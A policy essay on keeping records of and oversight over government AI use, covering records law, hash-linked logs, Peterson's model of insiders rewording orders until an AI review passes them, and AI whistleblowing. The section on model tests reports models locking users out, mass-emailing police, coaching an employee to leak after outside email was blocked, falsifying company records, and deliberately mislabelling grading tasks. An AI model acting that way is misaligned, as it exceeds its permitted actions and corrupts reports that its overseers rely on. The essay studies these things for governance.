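The Act does little to inform anyone while a president is in office, because the president alone controls access to the records until the term ends. After getting the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives, the president can also destroy records that lack historical or other value. If the Archivist thinks the records may be of special interest to Congress, the Archivist must notify Congress, and the president must wait at least 60 days but may then destroy them.

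The records usually become open to public requests within five years of the president leaving office. The president can restrict some categories, including defence material and confidential advice, for up to 12 years, although courts and congressional committees may obtain them sooner. If President Trump leaves office in January 2029, the public might not see a chatbot conversation from 2025 until 2034, or 2041 if he restricts it. Disclosure then could help historians and perhaps prosecutors, but it would come too late to stop a power grab.

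The Federal Records Act covers federal agencies. The National Archives advises them to keep a record of AI use if they rely on the results to make decisions or conduct official business, or build the results into an agency system. But each agency decides when a use counts as a record rather than a personal convenience. An official who asks a chatbot which employees seem disloyal could call the exchange brainstorming and not save it.

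The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request agency records, but agencies can withhold classified information, trade secrets and much of their internal deliberation. They also don't have to produce a prompt that nobody saved. The law does not cover the president's closest advisers. A journalist could request a tax official's prompts now, but would have to wait until after the presidency to request a White House aide's.

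### The challenge to the Presidential Records Act

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive legal advice, declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, arguing that Congress had exceeded its powers and violated the separation of powers. The next day the White House counsel told staff to continue preserving emails and other work documents, but to keep text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or action or contained unique information. According to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), a statement by a watchdog group that sued, staff did not have to keep even those messages if they considered them "ministerial".

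On 20 May Judge John Bates ruled that the Act is probably constitutional. He reasoned that Congress may declare future presidential records to be federal property. He also doubted that the burden was excessive, because presidents, including Trump in his first term, had complied for almost 50 years, and the White House had voluntarily imposed similar duties in its new guidance. Bates found a substantial risk that the government was no longer fully preserving records made on personal devices, records that the president or vice president created themselves, and records that the president discarded.

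Bates's preliminary injunction took effect on 26 May. It orders the White House Office, the National Security Council, DOGE and the president's advisers to comply with the Act in full, DRG News (2026) reported. They must also copy official texts and disappearing messages to an official account. But Bates put no restrictions directly on the president, the vice president or the National Archives, according to KRDO.

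The government appealed, claiming that papers created in the White House belong to Trump. At a hearing on 16 October, D.C. Circuit judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where a president's authority over his own work documents ends, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The court appears not to have ruled yet, and NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) suggests the case could reach the Supreme Court.

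For now, the Act remains in force and the injunction binds White House staff. An aide who uses a chatbot to draft an order has to preserve the exchange. The Act also applies when the president talks to a chatbot alone, but no court order directly enforces it in that case.

### The October 2026 request

On 29 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked President Trump how the White House preserves its AI conversations. According to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026), they wanted a closed briefing by 11 November on the rules for keeping prompts and outputs, contracts with AI suppliers, systems for detecting violations, cybersecurity, and access to the data. They also asked about any past incidents involving chatbots.

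Their letter cited press reports that Trump "spent hours" talking to Grok during a meeting with Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Raskin and Garcia argued that the Presidential Records Act covers both the questions and the answers.

In their letter, Raskin and Garcia also presented two military cases as examples of AI misuse. In one, an American strike on an Iranian elementary school killed 123 children. In the other, the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship, which they said could easily have started a war with China. About the school, though, they also wrote that if the military had relied on a chatbot's faulty advice, Americans had a right to know. Finding out whether it had would require the military's own logs, which the Federal Records Act covers.

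As minority members, Raskin and Garcia cannot issue a subpoena on their own. But the briefing they requested could show whether the White House keeps logs, without revealing what the president asked.

The White House could invoke executive privilege to keep the contents of its conversations with chatbots secret. The better argument for privilege here is that presidents might avoid asking awkward but useful questions if they expected Congress to read them. The usual argument, that advisers need secrecy to speak candidly, hardly applies to a chatbot.

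DiNapoli expects presidents to have an AI system in the Oval Office that draws on information from the whole government, and he proposes that Congress fund it only if it saves prompts, outputs and logs. This condition would work better than relying on a president to save each conversation, but it would not cover a commercial chatbot on a visitor's phone, because the chatbot needs no money from Congress. DiNapoli thought data leaks and other risks ruled out commercial tools for a president's strategic advice, but the reported Grok conversation had taken place the month before he published.

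### What to put in a log entry

A law that requires only "records of AI use" would let an agency save the final document and discard everything that explains it. A useful entry in the tax example would have six parts.

| Field | Example | What it would help establish |
|---|---|---|
| User | A deputy director, signed in with a personal security key | Who gave the instruction |
| Authority | The legal power the official relied on, and the name of the White House aide who asked | Whether the law allowed it and who was behind it |
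| Instruction | "Give more weight to donations to these 12 charities", plus the system prompt | What the official wanted |
| Model version | The exact model and settings in use at the time | Which system auditors should test |
| Output | A ranked list of 400 people | What the system produced |
| Action taken | 380 investigations opened after a 40-second review | Who was affected and whether anyone checked |

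The official could lie about the authority, but that would put a false statement on file. Software that neither the user nor the AI system controls should fill in the other fields. This software should also store the output itself, because the same model can give a different answer to the same prompt. If an AI agent sends messages or changes files, each action needs its own entry.

The last field records review time because Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests that auditors look for officials who approve AI recommendations faster than anyone could check them. He also warns that a language model can give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its decision. If the tax system's stated reason for its list is unpaid tax, investigators should compare the 400 people on it with others who owed as much but gave nothing to those charities.

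### How to detect a deleted entry

An official who can write to a log can usually delete from it too. A tamper-evident log makes deletions detectable by linking its entries with hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Even a small change to the data produces a different hash.

Real hash functions are too complicated to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. Each entry's contents are represented by a number. To get an entry's hash, the toy function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits. The log starts from an agreed value of 100.

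| Entry | Number for its contents | Previous hash, stored in the entry | Calculation | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An analyst asks for a list of people with unpaid tax | 412 | 100 | 7 × 100 + 412 = 1,112 | 112 |
| 2. The deputy director adds weight for the 12 charities | 583 | 112 | 7 × 112 + 583 = 1,367 | 367 |
| 3. The system opens 380 investigations | 275 | 367 | 7 × 367 + 275 = 2,844 | 844 |

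The agency sends the latest hash, 844, to an outside body. The deputy director then deletes entry 2. Entry 3 still contains entry 2's hash, 367, but the entry now before it has the hash 112, so an inspector can see that something is missing.

A more careful official would also rewrite entry 3 to contain 112. The log would then look consistent, but its final hash would be 7 × 112 + 275 = 1,059, which shortens to 059. The outside body has 844 on file, so the deletion is still detectable.

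The outside body never needs to see the entries. Nobody could learn about the donors or charities from the number 844, so even an intelligence agency could lodge its hashes without revealing its operations. To check the log, an inspector with permission to read it recalculates the final hash and compares it with the one on file.

The official could easily cheat the toy version by also changing the contents of entry 3 so that its number became 60, which would make the final hash 844 again. SHA-256, a common real hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement entry that gives the same result. Someone could still guess the contents of a very short entry, such as "approved", by hashing likely words until one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

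An agency that lodges a hash of its log once a day can still rewrite that day's entries beforehand. A mismatch proves that somebody changed the log but does not recover what they removed. For the most sensitive systems, the outside body could hold an encrypted copy of the log that it can open only with a court's permission. A law could also let courts presume that a missing entry would have counted against the government.

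The president must not be able to order the outside body to change its file. Fewer bodies qualify since 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. GAO or a court would be a safer choice. Publishing the hashes in a newspaper would also work, since they reveal nothing about the records and nobody could recall every copy.

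### Use that leaves no entry

Hashes protect only what enters the log. If a deputy director gets a list of donors from a chatbot on a personal phone, or from an open-weight model on a laptop, there is no entry to delete and every hash will match. Investigators who find the log intact could even wrongly conclude that nothing improper had happened.

An agency can make unlogged AI use harder by requiring a log entry for the action that follows. The tax authority's case software could refuse to open an investigation unless the official cites a valid entry. An official who got 380 names from a private chatbot would then have to enter a false reason for each one, and those false reasons would be much easier to find than one missing prompt.

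Auditors can also compare the log with records that others keep. If a supplier bills an agency for 10,400 requests in a month but the log contains only 10,000, the other 400 need an explanation. This comparison would not work for a model that the agency runs on its own computers, though records of computing time might reveal similar gaps.

Neither method would catch a president who asks a chatbot for advice and then gives an order in person. Logging is therefore a much stronger check on AI systems that act for the government than on those that advise its leader. Logging is still valuable, because a leader who wants to do without reluctant officials needs AI systems that can act in their place.

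### The Model and System Dossier

A log entry that names a model version is of little use if nobody knows how that version was tested. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a Model and System Dossier for each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide individual cases. It would describe:

- the system's purpose and how much discretion human reviewers have
- the data used to train and run it
- its measured performance, including for different groups of people
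- attempts to make it fail, and how the agency will monitor it in use
- what can be reconstructed about individual decisions
- every change to the system, and who may authorise one
- the supplier's terms, including audit rights and trade secrets

The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons that courts use to review an agency's decision. People could then challenge a decision on the grounds that the agency had tested its AI poorly. Systems with a larger effect on people would need fuller documentation.

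Caputo also wants a "material-model-change trigger". If an update significantly changed the results, the factors behind them or the people affected, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. For example, a new version of a benefits system might reject 30 per cent of claims when the old one rejected 20 per cent, which would change the rule claimants face even though no official had changed the written rule.

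Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable in return for thorough documentation and independent checks. This gives agencies a reason to cooperate, but it would be risky if the audit covered only accuracy and fairness. A system that put the president's orders above the law could pass such an audit and then be harder to challenge, so the audit would also have to test whose instructions the system follows.

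The choice of auditor matters for the same reason. Caputo suggests combining internal units, GAO and inspectors general, and a central reviewer, possibly within OMB, for high-impact systems. A reviewer within OMB would make sense for catching ordinary errors, but not for restraining a president.

The dossier would also miss some of the most dangerous uses. Choosing whom to investigate comes before any formal decision in a case, so the tax authority might not need a dossier for its selection system. Even a complete dossier describes the system, not each use of it. It might show that the deputy director was allowed to change the weights, but only the log would show that he changed them at an aide's request.

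### Regulations written with AI

When an American agency issues a regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its final choice. This can be extremely slow. In Caputo's example, a recent change to a single number in an air pollution standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. AI could draft the text and sort the comments much faster.

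Critics worry that nobody will be able to tell whether officials or AI did the reasoning behind a decision. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration pursues aggressive deregulation. The inventory is unlikely to resolve these concerns, because agencies don't have to say which rules their AI drafting tools helped write.

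The argument for disclosure is that the public has a right to reasons officials actually considered. If an AI system summarised 700,000 comments and left out the strongest objection, the people who raised that objection would want to know why the agency never answered it. Disclosure would also show whether a few political aides were using AI to rewrite hundreds of rules without the career experts who might have objected.

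The argument against disclosure is that an agency is responsible for its final text however it was written, and officials aren't expected to say which paragraphs an intern drafted. Labelling every use of AI could also give opponents of a rule an easy excuse to sue, and publishing early prompts could discourage officials from exploring ideas they later reject.

How an agency used AI matters more than whether it did. Disclosing that a chatbot corrected the agency's grammar is of little use. The agency should disclose when it used AI to choose which rules to repeal, decide which public comments deserved an answer, or write the justification, and it should keep the prompts so that a court or auditor can inspect them.

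### When a later government inherits the system

Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that careful procedures can eventually help the wrong leader. To use AI lawfully, a government sets up stable criteria and a review process that passes or flags proposed actions. A later executive inherits that process and can learn which actions it will pass.

If an executive wanted to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents, a few loyal aides could submit an order to an AI review system, see why the system flagged it, and reword and resubmit it until it passed. They would not need to persuade many officials to bend the rules. The final order might be legal on paper and still weaken the opposition.

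Peterson's mathematical model has three stages. A government inherits safeguards that are slow to change, decides how widely to use AI-assisted review, and then may lose power to an autocrat. The autocrat can break the rules openly or look for harmful actions that pass review. The chance that the disguised route succeeds is:

w = 1 − e^(−(b + cxs))

Here x is the share of official decisions that go through the system, and s measures how standardised the review is, from 0 to 1. The term b is the danger that exists without the system, and c reflects how easily insiders can exploit it. If A is the chance that open abuse succeeds, the chance that either route succeeds is:

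F = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − w)

Standardisation makes open abuse easier to detect, which lowers A, but it also raises w. Peterson assumes that the gains against open abuse shrink as procedures improve, so beyond some point more standardisation can do more harm than good. The table uses invented figures, with x = 0.8, b = 0.05 and c = 1 except in the last row.

| Design | s | Open abuse succeeds (A) | Disguised abuse succeeds (w) | Either succeeds (F) |
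|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose procedures | 0.2 | 60% | 19% | 68% |
| Moderate standardisation | 0.5 | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| Heavy standardisation | 0.9 | 15% | 54% | 61% |
| Moderate standardisation with better logs | 0.5 | 15% | 36% | 46% |
| Heavy standardisation with c cut to 0.5 | 0.9 | 15% | 34% | 44% |

The first three rows show Peterson's warning that some standardisation reduces the danger but more of it raises it again. He adds that governments under pressure to save money may expand AI faster than they build safeguards, and that later governments will probably undo only part of the expansion.

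His remedies reduce c, as in the last row. They include limiting how many versions of an action political leaders can submit, separating the people who test an action from those who carry it out, and giving courts or other bodies the means to reverse abuses quickly.

The argument depends on many actions being legally ambiguous and on insiders getting repeated, consistent feedback. Peterson acknowledges that clearer rules might reduce this ambiguity enough to cancel the effect. His model is theoretical, and he predicts what would happen after a change of government without presenting data on past cases.

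This does not undermine the case for logging. Peterson separates records that help overseers from standard criteria that help insiders, and in his model better records always reduce the danger (fourth row). However, this follows from his assumption that records affect only open abuse. A new government could train an AI system on years of old log entries to predict which orders would pass review, and the log would then raise w.

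Logs that include failed attempts can also expose officials who disguise the purpose of a request to get it past an AI system. If the log shows that aides submitted 40 versions of an order, and that the early ones named the opposition party's donors, a court has good evidence of what the aides wanted. If the log kept only the approved version, which may look innocent, the court would not have that evidence.

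Designs should therefore not give political leaders unlimited attempts, discard the failures, or let a new government search the whole archive freely. With free searching, a hostile executive could also find civil servants who had asked an AI system whether an order was legal. Searches by employee name should need approval from someone outside the executive, and each search should itself be logged.

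## Whistleblowers when AI replaces officials

Agencies compile their own AI inventories, presidents sign their own covert action findings, and an official can avoid a log by using a chatbot on a personal phone. Overseers who rely on such records learn mostly what the executive chooses to tell them. A whistleblower, an insider who reveals wrongdoing without permission, gives them a second account that the executive did not write. O'Keefe and colleagues expect four losses when AI agents replace officials, one of which is that fewer scandals will be exposed.

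### Two leaks

In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, later known as the Pentagon Papers. It took 36 analysts about a year and a half, ran to some 7,000 pages, and showed that several administrations had misled the public about the war. Daniel Ellsberg, one of the analysts, began photocopying it in October 1969. He first approached members of Congress, including Senator J. William Fulbright, but they did not publish it. The New York Times began publishing it on 13 June 1971. A court order stopped the articles until the Supreme Court ruled on 30 June that publication could resume. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison before a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

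In late 2003 American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and photographed what they did. Joseph Darby, a military policeman who had received the pictures from another soldier, gave them to army investigators in January 2004. Within days the military announced an investigation in a short press release that did not name the prison or describe the abuse. The public learned of the abuse in late April, when CBS broadcast the photographs. Courts-martial later convicted 11 soldiers, but nobody has a reliable count of how many others knew.

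In both the Pentagon Papers and Abu Ghraib cases, formal disclosure came first and achieved little. Senators had the Vietnam history, and the army had announced its investigation into Abu Ghraib, but the public reacted only once the press had the documents or pictures.

A model could now write a history from thousands of pages of documents for a single reader, without 36 analysts. Prison guards are much harder for AI to replace. Abuses that consist mainly of paperwork, such as choosing whom to investigate, are therefore likely to lose their witnesses first.

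### How the chance of exposure falls

Suppose each person who knows of an abuse has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in time, and each decides independently of the others. The chance that all n people stay silent is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of exposure is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

| People who know | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 87% |
| 36 | 52% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 1 | 2% |

If AI reduced the number of people from 100 to five, each of the five would need a 33 per cent chance of speaking up to restore the original 87 per cent chance that at least one person would.

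Potential whistleblowers may not decide independently, because the same threat can frighten them all at once. If each of 100 people independently has a 2 per cent chance of talking, the chance of exposure is 87 per cent. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the leader scares the whole group into silence, and that otherwise each person independently has a 4 per cent chance of talking. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of exposure falls to 49 per cent. In a group of five, the chance of exposure is nearly the same in both cases. Large groups therefore protect the public less than the first calculation suggests, though colleagues can also give each other courage.

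The 2 per cent figure is invented, and nobody can derive a better one from the two leaks, because the secrets that insiders kept cannot be counted. Each person's chance of leaking would probably fall as the group shrank, because a leader who needs only five people can pick the most loyal. If each of the five had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of exposure would be about 2.5 per cent.

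### What the law protects

Better legal protection can offset some of this loss by making each remaining person more willing to talk. If protection raised each person's chance of reporting an abuse from 2 to 10 per cent, at least one of five people would report it 41 per cent of the time. American law protects some groups of insiders much better than others.

| Who | Law and status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
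| Federal civilian employees | Whistleblower Protection Act, in force | Does not protect giving classified information to the press |
| Employees of federal contractors | Separate statutes for defence and civilian contracts, in force | Do not protect reports to the press; exclude intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence staff and contractors | Reporting procedure of 1998 and later bans on reprisals, in force | The executive judges most complaints of reprisal |
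| AI company employees in California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Covers few employees and mainly catastrophic risks |
| AI company employees nationwide | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 | Congress has not passed it |
| AI company employees nationwide | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026 | Not formally introduced; could displace state law |

Federal employees have the broadest formal protection. They may report lawbreaking, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or an "abuse of authority", which would cover an order to investigate opposition donors. But presidential appointees run the two agencies that handle their complaints of retaliation. Contractors' employees can report similar abuses to Congress or an inspector general, and can sue if the agency does not remedy the retaliation.

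Intelligence staff must normally take complaints to an inspector general, who passes urgent ones to the head of the agency. The agency head then has seven days to send them to Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence consulted the Justice Department and did not forward it on time. The procedure worked only because the inspector general, also an executive branch official, told the congressional committees that the complaint existed and was being withheld. They received it about three weeks late.

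Employees of AI companies may know things that no official does, such as whether a model contains a hidden loyalty, but speaking up can put their own money at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

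SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself, but it covers only people whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. An ordinary engineer who finds a suspicious training file might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. A separate California statute protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, but a secret loyalty may not break any law. New York's law is broader, and in September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

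Republican Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, but the defence bill stalled in the Senate the next month. In October the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for Grassley's bill.

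The Great American AI Act draft also contains new whistleblower protections, according to *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the law firm Brooks Pierce. Sayidali and colleagues rate Grassley's bill as stronger. The draft's override of state laws could raise doubts about the protections in SB 53.

Grassley's standard does not mention abuse of political power. An engineer who learned that a company was training a model to put the president above the courts would have to argue that this endangered public safety or national security. Congress could cover such cases explicitly by adding "abuse of authority", which federal employees can already report.

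### Government AI that reports abuses

If AI systems do the work of officials, engineers could try to design those systems to also report abuses. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send real-time updates to congressional committees or comply with subpoenas automatically. They also suggest that separate AI auditors could inspect government AI systems without revealing sensitive information.

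*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu et al., 2026) proposes rules for AI systems that report the organisation that makes or deploys them. A report would qualify as whistleblowing only if the system had legitimate access to the information, alleged real wrongdoing, used an authorised channel, and made a coherent claim that reliable evidence did not contradict. Reports would normally go first to the organisation's compliance office, then to an independent auditor, and finally to a regulator, though urgent cases could skip the compliance office. Investigators would know the reporter only by a pseudonym, and every attempt to look up the real identity would be logged.

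Reports about a head of government should go straight to someone outside the executive, because in an executive power grab the compliance office works for the suspect, whereas reporting to that office first makes sense for a company with one dishonest manager. A few narrow triggers for reporting would be easier to defend than a general instruction to report wrongdoing.

| What could trigger a report | Who could receive it |
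|---|---|
| An instruction to choose people for investigation by party, donations or political opinions | An auditor at GAO |
| An action that conflicts with a court order | The court that issued the order |
| An instruction to track or detain legislators | The leaders of every major party in the legislature |
| An attempt to turn off logging or replace the model without notice | An auditor at GAO |

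Whoever controls the model could disable this feature. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that the producer of an AI system can monitor and change its internal operation, while its users can adjust only its behaviour. A supplier could train the feature out of the next version, and an agency that runs an open-weight model could do so itself.

The triggers would therefore be safer in separate software that reads the log and that the agency cannot edit. That software could send the auditor a signal every day, even with nothing to report, so that a missing signal would be a warning. The agency could still feed it a false log, but it would have to keep inventing entries that matched its real investigations and payments.

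### How models behave in tests

Experiments show that models would be unreliable if left to decide for themselves when to report wrongdoing. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 would sometimes lock users out of systems or send mass emails to journalists and police. According to VentureBeat, this happened when the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative". The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench to test other companies' models in similar situations. Willison (2025) reported in *Recreating Theo’s SnitchBench with LLM* that models contacted the government in 77.8 per cent of runs when they had email and were told to act boldly.

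Anthropic used Petri, a tool in which one AI agent tests another in simulated situations, to investigate what leads models to report wrongdoing. Models received routine tasks at fictional organisations, with evidence of wrongdoing buried in the files. An AI judge scored their tendency to report it from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about 0.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 0.25. Scores fell sharply when the instructions gave the models less freedom to act, and also fell when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing.

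Some models tried to report organisations for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were following familiar story patterns instead of judging whether the acts were harmful.

Newer models rarely leaked in a different test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put 13 models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. The models could raise the matter internally, but the company's leaders told them to drop it. Each model was run 20 times, and confidential information was sent outside the company in 9 of the 260 runs, or about 3.5 per cent. No model did this more than three times, and six never did.

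That count leaves out a more complicated form of whistleblowing. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its emails to outsiders were blocked, so it gave the evidence to a junior employee and told her how to make it public. It warned her of the risks and said she didn't have to act, but also reminded her that outside researchers were relying on the false result. She eventually posted a question it had drafted. Lynch asked in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) who would be accountable, since nobody had instructed the model to coach her.

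Some models destroyed evidence instead of reporting it. In another of Lynch's scenarios, a company founder asked for help hiding a $35,000 payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records or created misleading ones in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's own laptop. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) also describes AI agents covering up fraud and violent crime for a company. Replacing an official with such a model would remove a witness, and the model could also destroy documents that might have made up for the missing testimony.

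These figures are a poor guide to how models would behave in a real ministry. *What can be learned from scary demos?* argues that the early reporting tests relied on unusual set-ups, and Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures. The 2025 and 2026 scenarios also differ too much to prove that models have become less willing to report. But the tests show that a few words in the instructions can change what a model does, and the executive would normally write those instructions.

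### False alarms, planted evidence and secrets

Even a low false alarm rate could overwhelm the people who receive the reports. Suppose a government AI system handles a million requests a year, of which ten are part of a real abuse. If it reports nine of the ten, but also reports one innocent request in a thousand, auditors get about 1,000 false alarms. To make most reports genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about one in 110,000. Limiting what triggers a report and having trained staff check each one first could help. Judges and party leaders should not receive unscreened alerts.

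AI could do the first check, but it might have its own reasons to give a wrong answer. Lynch and colleagues asked models to classify whether another model had followed instructions. When told that truthful answers would train future models to accept unethical work, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. A stricter definition cut this to 6.7 per cent, but the model then usually declined to answer.

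Someone could also plant false evidence. A foreign intelligence service might forge an order to arrest legislators so that an AI system would report it and start a constitutional crisis. A president could plant harmless cases to discredit the reporting system before doing anything serious. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists deliberate deception among the reasons Claude should usually raise concerns or decline a task instead of intervening alone. It adds that Claude often lacks context and could repeat the same mistake across many conversations. OpenAI's published rules go further and forbid its models from acting as law enforcers, for example by whistleblowing.

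A model that refuses without telling anyone does little to expose a power grab, because a leader can try another model. If the refusal goes into a log that an outside auditor can read, the auditor learns of the request without the model contacting anyone. This is a better default than autonomous whistleblowing because the auditor can check who sent the instruction before alarming anyone else, which reduces the damage from forged orders.

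Automatic alerts would also reduce leaks of lawful secrets. A model that emails a newspaper about a military operation that looks suspicious could expose a legitimate one. An automatic alert could contain only a log entry's number and the rule that triggered the alert, and a cleared auditor could read the entry on the agency's premises. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that attackers might exploit any reporting channel to extract confidential information, so the channel should carry as little information as possible.

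None of this binds a leader who can order a model without the reporting feature. Congress could refuse to fund systems that lack it and require suppliers to certify that it works, but a president could still have officials alter a model privately. Forethought argues that a leader cannot unilaterally remove some safeguards, such as government oversight and terms of service that technology enforces. A reporting feature would come closest to being such a safeguard if an auditor had to approve each version of the model before an agency's payment or case software would accept its output.

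### Keeping people in selected posts

A government could instead keep human officials in some jobs that AI could do more cheaply, partly so that they can see what is happening. Twenty such officials would give a 33 per cent chance of exposure in the earlier calculation. If strong legal protection raised each official's chance of speaking up to 5 per cent, the chance of exposure would rise to 64 per cent. These officials could also refuse to cooperate, as the colonel who controlled Seoul's airspace did.

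Which posts humans keep matters more than how many. An official who approves one tax investigation at a time might never notice that most of the targets are opposition donors, but the person who approves the selection rules would. It is also useful to keep humans in the jobs of changing a system prompt or replacing a model, judging whether an order is legal, and releasing weapons or approving military flights. Each person needs enough time and information to understand the decision.

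Human officials have an advantage over AI systems as potential whistleblowers because they can decide independently of one another whether to speak out. A president who wants to silence 20 officials has to persuade, frighten or replace each of them, and any one of them might disclose the attempt. If copies of one AI model do the work instead, a single change to the model can stop all of them from reporting misconduct, even if there are a thousand copies.

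Reserving posts for humans makes government slower and more expensive, and gives unelected officials another chance to obstruct lawful policies. It would be a poor choice where a delay of seconds could be fatal, such as in missile defence. A president may also fill the posts with loyalists. Staggered fixed terms and requiring a court or a bipartisan panel to approve any dismissal would make that harder, although the Supreme Court's recent support for presidential control makes the legality of such limits uncertain.

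Automatic alerts are better at catching known kinds of abuse among millions of requests, but people can recognise abuse that nobody thought to write a rule for. A sensible arrangement would use both and let the officials in these posts read the alerts, so that an agency could not hide a warning just by cutting the connection to the outside auditor.

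## How legislatures, courts and voters use the information

Suppose a committee of Congress has a log that shows a presidential aide directing the tax authority towards opposition donors. One of the donors has sued, and newspapers have reported the story. The committee, the judge and the voters can each respond, if they are willing and act quickly enough.

### What Congress can do without the president

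Congressional committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. Enforcing a subpoena against the executive is much harder than issuing one. Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute a witness who refuses, but the department works for the president. Congress can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, about whether President Trump had obstructed an investigation. He did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

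Congress can get records more easily from AI suppliers than from the executive branch. A supplier has its own copies of contracts and invoices, cannot claim executive privilege for itself, and will probably still want Congress's goodwill after the president leaves office. But a president can sue to stop a company from handing over its records. Trump did so in 2019 when a committee asked his accountants for his financial papers, and the dispute lasted more than three years.

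Congress can also refuse to fund a surveillance system. The executive may not spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so either chamber can block new money by not approving it. Congress has less control over money it has already granted. A 2025 law gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement about $75 billion that it can spend until September 2029. An agency that runs a free open-weight model on its existing computers may need hardly any new money.

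Impeachment is the most drastic response. The House can impeach a president by a simple majority, but the Senate needs two thirds to convict. In February 2021, 57 of 100 senators voted to convict Trump of inciting the attack on the Capitol, ten too few. Some senators who voted to acquit argued that the Senate could not try a former president. Of the ten House Republicans who had voted to impeach, four lost their next primary and four did not run again.

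It's hard to see what further disclosure could have achieved in that case, since most of the senators had been in the building during the attack. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that partisanship drives Congress more than any shared wish to defend its constitutional powers does, and a member who expects to lose a primary for disloyalty has a strong reason to stay loyal regardless of the evidence.

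Legislators sometimes vote against a president of their own party. South Korea's National Assembly impeached President Yoon 11 days after he declared martial law, with 204 votes in favor. The opposition had only 192 members, so at least 12 members of Yoon's party must have joined them. Although the self-coup was very public, the motion passed with only four votes more than the 200 it needed.

### What the November 2026 election changed

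Party loyalty also makes Congress a stronger check when the president's opponents control it. Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 midterm elections, after two years in which, according to Kurlowski and Knotts, in *Democrats in House poised to investigate the Trump Administration*, the Republican Congress had ignored its power to investigate. From 3 January 2027 the Democratic caucus will have 56 senators and, by NBC News's estimate, 259 of the 435 representatives, as reported by Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

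| Action | Votes required | Republicans needed if Democrats stay united |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a subpoena | A committee majority, or sometimes the chair alone | None |
| Reject a nominee | A Senate majority | None |
| Impeach the president | A House majority | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 senators | 4 |
| Override a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives, if all vote | 11 senators and 31 representatives |
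| Convict the president after impeachment | 67 senators, if all vote | 11 |

The election therefore changed what Congress can find out much more than what it can enact. In October, Raskin and Garcia asked how the White House keeps records of its conversations with AI systems, but they could not compel an answer. Garcia is now likely to chair the House oversight committee, according to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans* (2026), and could then subpoena those records.

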